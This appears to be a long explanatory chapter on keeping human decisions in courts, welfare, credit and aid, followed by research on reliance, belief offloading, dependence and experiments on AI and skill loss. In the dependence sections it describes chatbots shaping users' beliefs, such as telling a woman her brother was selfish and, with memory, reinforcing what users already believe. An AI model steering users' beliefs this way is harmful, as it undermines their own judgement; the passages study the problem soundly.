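More recent rules deal with language models, which can draft a whole judgment. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, makes them personally responsible for everything produced in their name. Interim guidance for the American federal courts, from July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. In the European Union, a recital to the AI Act states that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. China's Supreme People's Court went furthest in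 2022, when it ruled that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced it becomes, and that judges remain responsible.

That last rule can't rest on accuracy, since it would apply even to a perfect machine. The argument from responsibility and Susienka's argument from respect both support it to some extent. Huq's objection to punishing people on the basis of frequencies is another reason to be careful with risk scores. None of these rules stops a judge from asking a model for a first draft. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew error-filled orders that their staff had used AI to help write. Both orders had been issued under a human judge's name, so the formal rule did not prevent the errors.

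### Benefits, credit and jobs

European law comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant and cutting a benefit can all have such effects.

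The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The consent exception matches the earlier conclusion about respect, that people should normally be able to waive a human decision. But consenting isn't much of a choice for someone who needs a loan this week and finds only automated lenders.

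The word "solely" leaves the biggest gap in Article 22, because an organisation can avoid the article by involving a person, though how much that person has to do is a separate problem. The European Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, in a case where the German credit agency SCHUFA produced a score and a bank refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a council couldn't avoid Article 22 merely because its software supplier calculates nine hours and the council sends the letter.

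Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it gives nobody a right to a human decision. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) points out that they also include deciding, on behalf of public authorities, who is eligible for essential benefits. An officer with these powers is only on the loop, and she could watch the software decide every case without violating the article. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by face or another physical trait. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive that rule for police and border work, where a false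 match may do the most harm.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments affecting both articles, called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal left the wording of Article 14 of the AI Act unchanged but postponed the duties on these high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It recast Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and specified that a company may treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would settle a long dispute in favour of lenders and employers. The two sets of amendments are separate bills, so anyone relying on either article should check its consolidated text.

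Mr Doyle's council is in Britain, so British law applies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22 for most decisions, provided that people can contest them and get a human to intervene. It kept the stricter rule for decisions based on sensitive data. The council's software reads letters from Mr Doyle's doctor, so his assessment would probably still fall under that rule, while a decision about his parking permit would not.

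### A queue without rejections

Nowak's Conflux Laboratory is developing software to help aid agencies decide whom to help first. Under his rule, the system may build a queue for people to review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". He thinks technology should change slowly wherever a mistake would deprive someone of aid. He adopts the AI Act's duties voluntarily, because the provision on benefits clearly covers a charity working on its own caseload only when it acts for a public authority. So far he has trained the model only on an invented population.

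The rule treats the two kinds of mistake differently. If software wrongly moves a family up the queue, a reviewer will see the file and can correct the mistake, but the file of a family it wrongly rejects may never reach anyone. The evidence on existing methods suggests that wrongful rejections are very common. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53% of those eligible. The other methods Togo could have used at the time selected people by where they lived and would have missed 55% to 67%. The usual household survey would have missed about 37%, but Togo lacked the register it required. So excluding the software wouldn't have reduced wrongful rejections, and a reviewer who saw only the selected households couldn't have corrected them.

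Ranking people in a queue can also deny them aid when there isn't enough for everyone. In 2025, UN-coordinated humanitarian appeals received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion sought. If an agency has food for 1,000 families and its software ranks 4,000, the family ranked 3,900th will go hungry even though nobody rejected it. Reviewers who start at the top will never reach its file. The rule needs additional safeguards, such as having people review a random sample from the bottom of the queue and letting families who know they are there ask for a review.

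### Lessons from expert agencies

A reviewer who does open a file may know too little to judge whether the software's output is correct. Caputo argues that legislatures and courts have long had a similar problem with expert agencies. A judge can't tell whether a safety limit for a chemical is correct, but she can check that the agency considered the whole record and gave reasons. American courts also require the agency's true reasons, not plausible ones invented afterwards. Agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and respond to comments, which brings in local knowledge that experts lack.

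Publication might have exposed the fault described earlier, in which software treated missed visits as unneeded, because carers would probably have noticed it in the first draft of the rules. The demand for true reasons is harder to apply to a language model because its stated reasons may not be the true ones, as with the marked essay. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and written reasoning could eventually give a better guarantee that its stated reasons are true than people can give about their own.

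Administrative law also has a method for deciding how much human attention a case deserves. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability payments without a prior hearing, partly because those decisions relied on medical reports and the recipients were less likely to be destitute. The court weighed three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government.

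This is close to the earlier calculation of when an officer's review is worth its cost. By that test, a cut of five hours justifies a visit, but a renewal of fourteen hours doesn't. The result may change if the software improves, and supporters of a fixed list of reserved decisions want to avoid such changes.

### The Non-Delegable Core

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose such a list. Their "Non-Delegable Core", an idea that Zeynep Engin and David Hand introduced in 2025, contains the government decisions that no algorithm may legitimately make, however capable it is. A decision belongs to the core if it meets any one of four tests:

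- it determines someone's fundamental rights;
- it exercises coercive power;
- its consequences are irreversible;
- it requires moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify in advance.

Engin and colleagues argue that a human must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding" these matters, so supervising from a distance or reviewing the output later is not enough. They say accountability requires someone whom others can punish, remove or overrule. Public authority must also pass from the people governed to the decision-maker through an unbroken chain, which they think can include only humans. And someone must be able to answer even for consequences that nobody foresaw. Their argument, unlike Weizenbaum's, would hold even if computers were wise.

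They also describe a paradox in which better software makes human authority harder to keep. As software improves, an official finds it harder to justify overruling it, so she defers more often, and regular deference amounts to delegation. Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people on benefits. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The example supports the demand for accountability better than it supports the paradox, because the software wasn't very capable. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, even though people with seasonal work earn different amounts each fortnight.

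Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people write the rules the software follows, so its decisions are already human. They reply that core decisions are by definition ones for which rules written in advance are inadequate. Another objection is that a second AI system could check the first. They reply that this only lengthens the chain, which still doesn't end with a person. The objection they take most seriously is that good software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They agree that it can be, but reply that this improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

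### Do the tests pick out too much?

Read literally, the tests cover a great many decisions. A speeding fine is coercive, so an official would have to be present for every photograph from a speed camera. An automatic penalty for filing a tax return late is also coercive. Almost any decision has some irreversible consequence, since even if a pension is delayed by only a week, the pensioner can't get that week back. A state pension may be a fundamental right in some countries, so the tests could forbid software from granting one automatically to everybody who turns 67.

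Engin and colleagues would probably reject some of these readings. In a footnote, they limit fundamental rights to those whose violation nobody can adequately remedy. That excludes a pension paid a week late, but it also makes the rights test largely the same as the irreversibility test. They leave the exact boundary in areas such as welfare and immigration to later work.

Their reply about human-written rules works only for decisions that require contextual judgement. Rules written in advance are adequate for a late tax return. If the deadline was 31 January and the return arrived on 9 February, the penalty is £100. Parliament made that decision, and software can apply it. So the reply doesn't answer the objection for coercive decisions that need no judgement. Either such decisions don't belong in the core, or including them needs another argument.

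The demand for presence has a similar weakness. Engin and colleagues describe accountability before algorithms through a minister who bore personal responsibility for every decision made under her authority. She was absent from most of those decisions. They could answer that a civil servant was present, but Parliament held the minister to account, not the civil servant. A chain of accountability from the software to the director of care who adopted it, then to the councillors and the voters, also ends in people.

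A human who is present therefore mainly adds judgement about the particular case, and the respect that Susienka thinks an official owes to someone whose life is about to change. This suggests replacing the "or" between the tests with a narrower rule. A human should make a public decision if it requires contextual judgement and also threatens a fundamental right, uses coercion or risks irreversible harm. Prison sentences and contested cuts to care would still need a human decision, but speed camera cases and late tax returns would not. It would also leave officials more time for the cases that need them. This matters because, as Engin and colleagues themselves argue, a government also fails people if it refuses to use a system that would materially improve their lives.

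The narrower rule would have let Robodebt calculate debts automatically, but an official who applied the same averaging method to each case would have produced the same unlawful debts. The government needed either a lawful method or officials with the time and authority to ask for payslips.

Engin and colleagues have a better remedy for faults of this kind, which they call the aggregate level of the core. A social network does little damage to democracy by removing one post, but millions of removals can narrow what the public gets to discuss. Because nobody could be present for each decision, they ask for an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and has the power to correct it. Such a body might have noticed in Robodebt's first months that an unusual number of seasonal workers were being told they owed money.

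The table applies the four tests to the decisions in this section. The original rule puts a public decision in the core if it gets at least one "yes". The narrower rule requires a "yes" for judgement and at least one other test. Several entries are debatable, especially those marked "perhaps".

| Decision | Fundamental right | Coercive power | Irreversible harm | Contextual judgement | Rule in late 2026 |
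|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon attacks a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | General laws of war; no specific treaty |
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Political commitments to human control |
| Prison sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A judge decides, sometimes with a risk score |
| Fine from a speed camera | No | Yes | No | Rarely | Often automated, with an appeal |
| Cut to Mr Doyle's care | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Yes | Limits on fully automated decisions |
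| Renewal of his fourteen hours | Perhaps | No | No | Rarely | The same limits |
| Refusal of a loan | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | GDPR Article 22, with exceptions |
| Rejection of a job applicant | No | No | Rarely | Yes | GDPR Article 22; oversight duties in the AI Act |
| Refusal of food aid | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Nowak's rule: only a person may refuse |
| Last place in the queue for food aid | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Nowak's rule: software may assign it |

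## When reliance on AI becomes unhealthy dependence

A law can reserve a decision for an officer, but she may still be unable to make it without the software. After years of accepting its drafts, she may have forgotten how to assess people, or she may still have the skill but no longer trust herself to use it. People often call both problems "dependence". The table distinguishes six terms and illustrates each with an invented case that involves the others as little as possible.

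| Term | Meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on an AI system's output | An officer assesses a resident herself, then adds two hours because the software rightly points out a fall she had missed |
| Overreliance | Following an AI system when it is wrong | On her first day with the software, an officer accepts a mistaken cut |
| Cognitive offloading | Letting a tool do mental work | Anne sets her phone to remind her when her father takes his tablets, and could easily go back to a paper list |
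| Belief offloading | Letting a tool form one's beliefs | A chatbot once told Anne that her brother was selfish, and she still treats him that way a year after deleting the app |
| Deskilling | Loss of an ability through lack of practice | A manager who last assessed a resident ten years ago can no longer do it, but she doesn't use AI and her job doesn't require the skill |
| Dependence | A lasting state in which a person cannot, or feels unable to, do without the AI system | An officer checks every draft and does well in training exercises without software, but can't bring herself to start a real file when it is down |

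Overreliance is a form of reliance, and belief offloading is a form of cognitive offloading, so the first in each pair can't occur without the second. All six can occur without trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. An officer may distrust the software and follow it anyway because the council gives her no time to do anything else.

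### Letting a chatbot form one's beliefs

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets three conditions for belief offloading. The person holds a belief at least partly because of an AI system's output, reasons from or acts on that belief, and continues to do so later and in other situations. The paper first requires all three conditions but then says the first two may be enough, so the definition is a little loose.

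In one example, a woman asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with her partner. If the chatbot only helps with the wording, she has offloaded some writing. But it may add that her partner was inconsiderate. If she then starts an argument believing that he doesn't respect her, and interprets his later behaviour the same way, she has offloaded a belief, though she may feel that she worked it out herself.

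Another example is less convincing. A newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. He keeps shopping there and comes to think of himself as the sort of person who does, although his own views would have led him to the cheaper Aldi. A neighbour could have had the same effect. Guingrich and colleagues would answer that a neighbour passes on a belief she already holds, while a chatbot puts together a view he wouldn't have reached alone. That difference hardly matters to the newcomer. It matters more whether he has his own reason for shopping at Waitrose and would leave if that reason turned out to be false.

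Asking a chatbot for the arguments on both sides of a policy is assistance if the person then makes up her own mind, although the paper calls this "belief delegation".

### Measuring misplaced reliance

Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. To see what the advice changed, a researcher has to know what the person thought before receiving it. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step design, in which people can answer, see the AI's answer, and then answer again.

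Suppose the council tests an officer this way on 100 old files. For each, she says whether the resident needed help at night, and the council knows from later events whether she was right.

| Her first answer | The software's answer | Files | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | Unchanged |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | She switches in 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | She stays put in 5 |
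| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Unchanged |

Her overreliance is 6 out of 12, or 50%, and her underreliance is 5 out of 25, or 20%. The other 63 files don't count, because when she already agrees with the software, nobody can tell whether it influenced her.

Her overreliance percentage is far higher than her underreliance percentage, but the two led to almost the same number of mistakes, six and five. With the software's help, she gets 84 answers right instead of 70. The software alone would have got 83 right, so her judgement adds one correct answer. She would have got 95 right if she had always known whether to trust her own answer or the software's. A council that measured only how often her final answers matched the software's would get 89%, which shows neither her mistakes nor how much she and the software each contributed.

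The result also depends on which files a researcher counts. The software was wrong in 17 files altogether, and the officer's final answer matched it in 11, so a measure that counts all 17 would put her overreliance at 65%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. They also may not apply to experienced officers, since 20 of the 22 studies tested novices.

### The Offloading Score

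This method needs a correct answer and a moment when the person accepts or rejects the AI's answer. But someone building a website with an AI system may send it dozens of requests in an afternoon, keep half a suggestion and rewrite the rest. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance in such work by estimating how much of it the person would otherwise have done herself.

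The Offloading Score measures the share of a job's steps that AI saved the user. To calculate it, the researchers record the user's keystrokes, clicks and screen, and divide the session into n steps. A language model then replaces each step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have needed without it. If the whole job would have taken m steps without AI, the score is (m − n)/m.

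Suppose an officer writes an assessment in six steps and uses AI for two of them, summarising a year of visit notes and drafting the letter. Without AI, the summary would have taken her five steps and the letter three. Adding the four steps she did alone gives a total of twelve steps without AI, so her score is (12 − 6)/12, or 0.5.

To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 experienced freelance developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should give the hurried group a higher score. The hurried group scored 0.451 and the other group 0.308. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 2% of such experiments. The hurried group's code also had a larger share written by AI, but the difference was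 not large enough to rule out chance in so small a study. The two groups rated their mental effort about the same.

A high score isn't necessarily bad. Developers with higher scores generally understood their own programs less well, but some scored fairly high and still understood theirs. These developers had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks.

The score counts every step equally, so it can mislead when one step matters more than the rest. For example, Anne could ask a chatbot only whether her brother was selfish, then write every word of her letter to him herself. Her score would be low even though the chatbot's answer had shaped the whole letter.

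### How young adults describe dependence

The Offloading Score covers a single session, but dependence continues over time. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey about dependence, conducted in the summer of 2025 with 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Respondents explained in their own words what dependence meant, and about a quarter of them (74) agreed that they were dependent.

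Participants' descriptions of reliance on AI had three elements. The first was constant use, often for everything from fact-checking to planning. The second was efficiency, which could change a person's role, as when a programmer stopped writing code and mostly reviewed it. The third was letting AI do their thinking. One participant relied completely on AI to pass a maths class, and another felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision.

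Many participants also felt that their abilities were fading, though the study didn't test whether they were. People can lose confidence in an ability before they lose the ability itself. One participant felt "almost helpless" at times without a chatbot, despite knowing that it was possible to learn without one.

The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length made no clear difference. Milton and colleagues note that some American states require companion chatbots to display a warning after three hours of use. Someone who asks for a minute's help thirty times a day would not see that warning. The requirement also covers the wrong product for most of the dependent group, since only five of the 74 mentioned using chatbots for companionship.

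The participants also answered questions from existing scales of AI dependence. Those who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements meant to detect it, such as that they felt anxious or upset when they couldn't use a chatbot. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales, which draw on addiction research, miss what dependence is like for these users. But some participants may simply have used "dependent" to mean that they used chatbots a lot. The sample came from a paid survey site and a newsletter for interns, so it can't show how common either case is among young adults.

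### When dependence is unhealthy

A person can depend on something without being worse off. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, accepts reliance that the user "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But if she has said she wants to improve, the model should take that into account. It may also give emotional support, but should make clear that other sources of support matter too.

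OpenAI's rules about relationships were stricter than Anthropic's. Its *Model Spec* (2025) forbade its models any relationship that undermined a user's capacity or desire for contact with other people, and no user could switch that rule off. A man who had thought it over and wanted a chatbot as his only companion might pass Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's models still weren't supposed to take that role. They were also supposed to help users make big decisions without deciding for them. If someone asked whether to leave a boyfriend, the model was supposed to ask what had changed instead of answering "yes".

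In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Both companies are describing intentions, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use don't yet fully match the document.

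Asking whether a person would, on reflection, endorse how she uses AI respects her freedom to live as she likes, and it identifies some clear cases of unhealthy dependence. One participant in the young adults study turned to chatbots too quickly despite knowing that doing the work would probably be better. But AI may have shaped what a person endorses. If a chatbot has convinced Anne that she writes badly, she will endorse letting it write all her letters. The test also ignores the effects on other people. An officer may be glad never to assess anyone unaided again, but Mr Doyle needs her to notice when the AI's draft is wrong.

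A useful test is therefore whether the person has lost an ability that she or someone else still needs. The programmer who now reviews code still needs to understand it, and noticed this skill fading from lack of practice. The test suits work better than private life, where people may value an ability they don't need. For example, someone who could rely on a chatbot for French may still be sorry to lose her own.

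Many scales measure dependence by distress or paralysis when the tool is missing. OpenAI uses a related idea, "emotional reliance", which Search Engine Journal describes as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Distress alone is a poor test. A blind man whose phone reads his post aloud would be upset to lose it, but nobody should want him to need it less. An officer who has lost skills by relying on software may feel calm, especially if the software never breaks down.

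Distress at losing access is a more useful warning sign. Someone who panics when her chatbot is offline has a reason to ask whether she wants to need it this much, and what she can no longer do without it. If she has thought it through and is content, and nobody needs the ability she has lost, it is hard to say what is unhealthy about her reliance.

### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

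People worried about unhealthy dependence long before AI. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god who offers writing to an Egyptian king. The king objects that people who rely on writing will stop using their memories and will seem wise without being so. He had a point about memory. Guingrich and colleagues cite the "Google effect", in which people don't bother to remember what they expect to look up again. But hardly anyone would give up writing for a better memory.

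The same goes for calculators and satellite navigation. A driver who can't cross a city without her phone has lost an ability and will be stuck when the battery dies, but her life is probably easier overall. People who worry about AI may be making the same mistake as the king.

The comparison shows that dependence on AI isn't unhealthy merely because people lose a skill, are helpless without the tool, or can't check its answers, though these are common complaints. Askell and Carlsmith point out that people rely on good doctors and encyclopedias without being able to verify what they learn. They think relying on AI can be just as healthy, as long as the AI is reliable and people would trust it less if it weren't.

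It is harder to know when to trust a chatbot than a calculator, which is right so consistently that its user never has to wonder which answers to believe. A chatbot may be excellent on tax law and wrong about a local bus, in the same confident tone, so users need some knowledge of their own to tell which answers are right. This difference will matter less as AI systems become more reliable.

Chatbots also differ from older tools in ways that better accuracy won't change. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still has to notice that a restaurant bill can't be £4,000. A chatbot can take over the arithmetic, that check and the choice of restaurant. Satellite navigation picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen, whereas many people ask chatbots what to do with their lives.

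Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can also adapt to its user. Guingrich and colleagues warn that a chatbot with a memory is likely to produce answers that fit what the user already believes. Since people tend to look for confirmation, each conversation may leave the user more certain of those beliefs.

They also worry, as in the earlier case of voters, about millions of people relying on the same few models. This differs less from older technology, because a few firms also supply most of the world's online maps and search results. But a company can now influence people's values through private conversations, where nobody else sees what each person was told.

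Using AI for facts and sums is mostly like using older tools. When people use it to decide what to want or whom to believe, it is more like an adviser than a calculator, and people have long recognised that someone can depend too much on an adviser. For example, friends would worry about an adult who couldn't choose a restaurant without calling his mother, but not about one who needed a map to get there.

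## What experiments show about skill, persistence and attachment

A pupil who uses a chatbot can hand in better homework but learn less from doing it, so researchers must test her without the chatbot to measure what she learned. Most of the experiments below did this, usually within an hour or two. Some found that AI left people worse at the task and others found that it left them better. Part of the difference seems to come from how people used the AI.

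### Fractions after the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had a chatbot that already held each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After twelve problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

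On those last three problems, the chatbot group solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. The chatbot group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. But the comparison was seriously flawed because the researchers left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People who couldn't do fractions would usually fail that second test in the control group, but in the chatbot group they could pass it by copying the chatbot's answers. The researchers therefore dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the chatbot group. If none of the people they dropped could have solved any of the last three problems, both full groups would have averaged about 55%.

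The second experiment fixed this by giving all 667 participants a short test before anyone saw a chatbot. The researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude, and dropped about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap shrank: people who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for the others, or roughly one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 2% of such experiments. Chatbot users still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance.

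In the third experiment, 201 people answered five reading comprehension questions about short texts, with or without a chatbot, and then three more alone. On those three, the chatbot group got 76% right, compared with 89% for the control group. The chatbot group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%, counting answers given in under five seconds as skips because that is too fast to have read the text.

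The reading result is better evidence about effort than the fractions result. Adults don't become much better readers over five questions, so the control group can't have gained much from the extra practice. A more likely explanation for the gap is that the people who lost the chatbot stopped trying. Practice does help with fractions, and many of the chatbot's users had skipped it, so they may have ended up behind the control group without getting any worse. To show that AI caused the impairment they describe, Liu and colleagues would have needed a third group that spent those ten minutes on something unrelated.

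The setting may also exaggerate the loss of effort. Participants had nothing to gain from a right answer, so they had less reason to keep going than a pupil in an exam. Some were probably annoyed that the chatbot had been taken away.

### Asking for hints and asking for answers

After the second experiment, the people with a chatbot reported how they had used it. The table compares them with the control group.

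| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards | Change in solve rate since the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| None, though it was available | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group, with no chatbot | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People chose for themselves what to ask for, so the differences in the table may not mean that answers do harm and hints don't. People who ignored the chatbot and people who never had one both essentially solved the problems alone, yet those who ignored it solved 89% and the others 77%. Most of that gap presumably comes from the kind of person who turns down answers. The 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers could have a similar cause. All these groups had done about equally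 well on the first test, but it consisted of three easy problems and wouldn't have revealed much about how they differed.

Hints didn't put anyone ahead, either. People who asked for them did about as well as the control group.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among programmers, with the same weakness. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). They weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to it.

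The researchers watched the screen recordings and grouped the assistant's users by how they had worked. Four people who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The highest score, 86%, came from only two people, who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood.

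The control group may have learned from its mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out each one, while the typical AI user ran into only one. The quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI system's work.

Participants who use AI when they aren't supposed to could affect the results of many online experiments. In an early trial by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers switched to another recruitment site and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Liu and colleagues only asked their participants not to use AI, so some participants may have used it for the "unaided" scores in their experiments.

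Researchers can get better evidence by deciding what kind of AI help each person gets. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics and then took an exam without AI. Students who practised with a plain version of GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. Others used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam as students who had practised without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, counts this study among the few that support strong conclusions about how an AI system should help.

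Besides giving hints, the tutoring version had the correct solutions in its instructions, whereas the plain chatbot got the problems right only about half the time. Some of the plain chatbot's harm may therefore have come from wrong answers, and a newer model would give fewer of them. The tutoring version more than doubled students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their exam results, so a teacher who looked only at the practice would have overestimated how much it helped them learn.

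Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments, including Bastani's, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards doing their own thinking did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift an average student above about 58% of her classmates. In the other two experiments, steering made no detectable difference to learning. In one of those, students given written advice pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam.

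Hints can also be too little help for a beginner. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which AI gave 329 students feedback on their work. Students who were told what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with students who received only prompts to reflect. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with her essay may get nothing from being asked how to improve it.

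### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes also ran an experiment, which is the best evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbots harm learning. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT. All the students then took a test without AI. A week later, they came back for an unannounced second test and essay, again without AI.

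Students who had been given access to ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher a week later. The later gap is less certain, because chance alone would produce one at least that large in about 7% of such experiments. On the first test, more students in the ChatGPT group broke the rules by looking things up, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gap to 0.15. Nobody seems to have cheated on the second test.

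Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, and they spent less of their time writing and more reading. Seven had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. The group was small and its members chose to work that way, but the pattern fits the experiments in which researchers decided how participants used AI.

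Contractor and Reyes found a similar average gain, 0.19 standard deviations, across 14 earlier experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. Many of the experiments used specially designed tutors or had a teacher in the room. In the largest classroom trial they describe, in Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes either carried on as usual or spent half their weekly lessons with a version of Google's Gemini built to guide pupils. After eight weeks, the pupils with Gemini were ahead by 0.26 standard deviations.

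AI can also help people practise a skill without doing the task for them. Fan cites a trial in which 968 people practised replying to others with empathy while an AI system assessed their attempts and coached them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of what the researchers measured, which is a very large effect.

Some trials found no clear benefit to learning. In a university course on mathematical proof, described in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026), a random half of 153 students got early access to AI help. Their homework scores rose by about 2.6 points, but there was no real difference in the exam, where they averaged 70.0 and the other students 71.5. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), AI recommendations made no significant difference to physics scores overall, though the weakest third improved by 0.67 standard deviations. Ordinary workbook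 answers and explanations seemed to help those students about as much, so they may have needed more help, whether or not it came from AI.

The Middlebury result may not carry over to homework. Participants all had 35 minutes and little else to do, so ChatGPT couldn't save them time. At home, a student can use it to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users did worse in exams mainly if they rushed their homework. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did equally well. Again, the students chose their own pace, so those who rushed may have been less interested to begin with.

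People can also misjudge how much AI would teach them. The Middlebury students who hadn't used ChatGPT guessed that it would have added 25.5 percentage points to their later test scores, but the real effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use it were closer, guessing 3.0.

### Losing a skill one already has

Relying on AI may keep a student from ever acquiring a skill, and it could also cause an officer who has assessed residents for twenty years to lose one. There is much less evidence on this second risk, and the best-known study is about colonoscopy.

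Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after. If the two groups of patients were similar, doctors missed adenomas in about six more people per hundred after the AI was introduced.

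This study compared two periods, and its subtitle describes it as observational. Some later papers call it a randomised trial, perhaps because the centres were also taking part in one. The patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the later months. Deskilling is a plausible explanation, especially for a task that depends on constant attention, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have got used to the software pointing things out and looked less carefully without it, in which case they might recover quickly.

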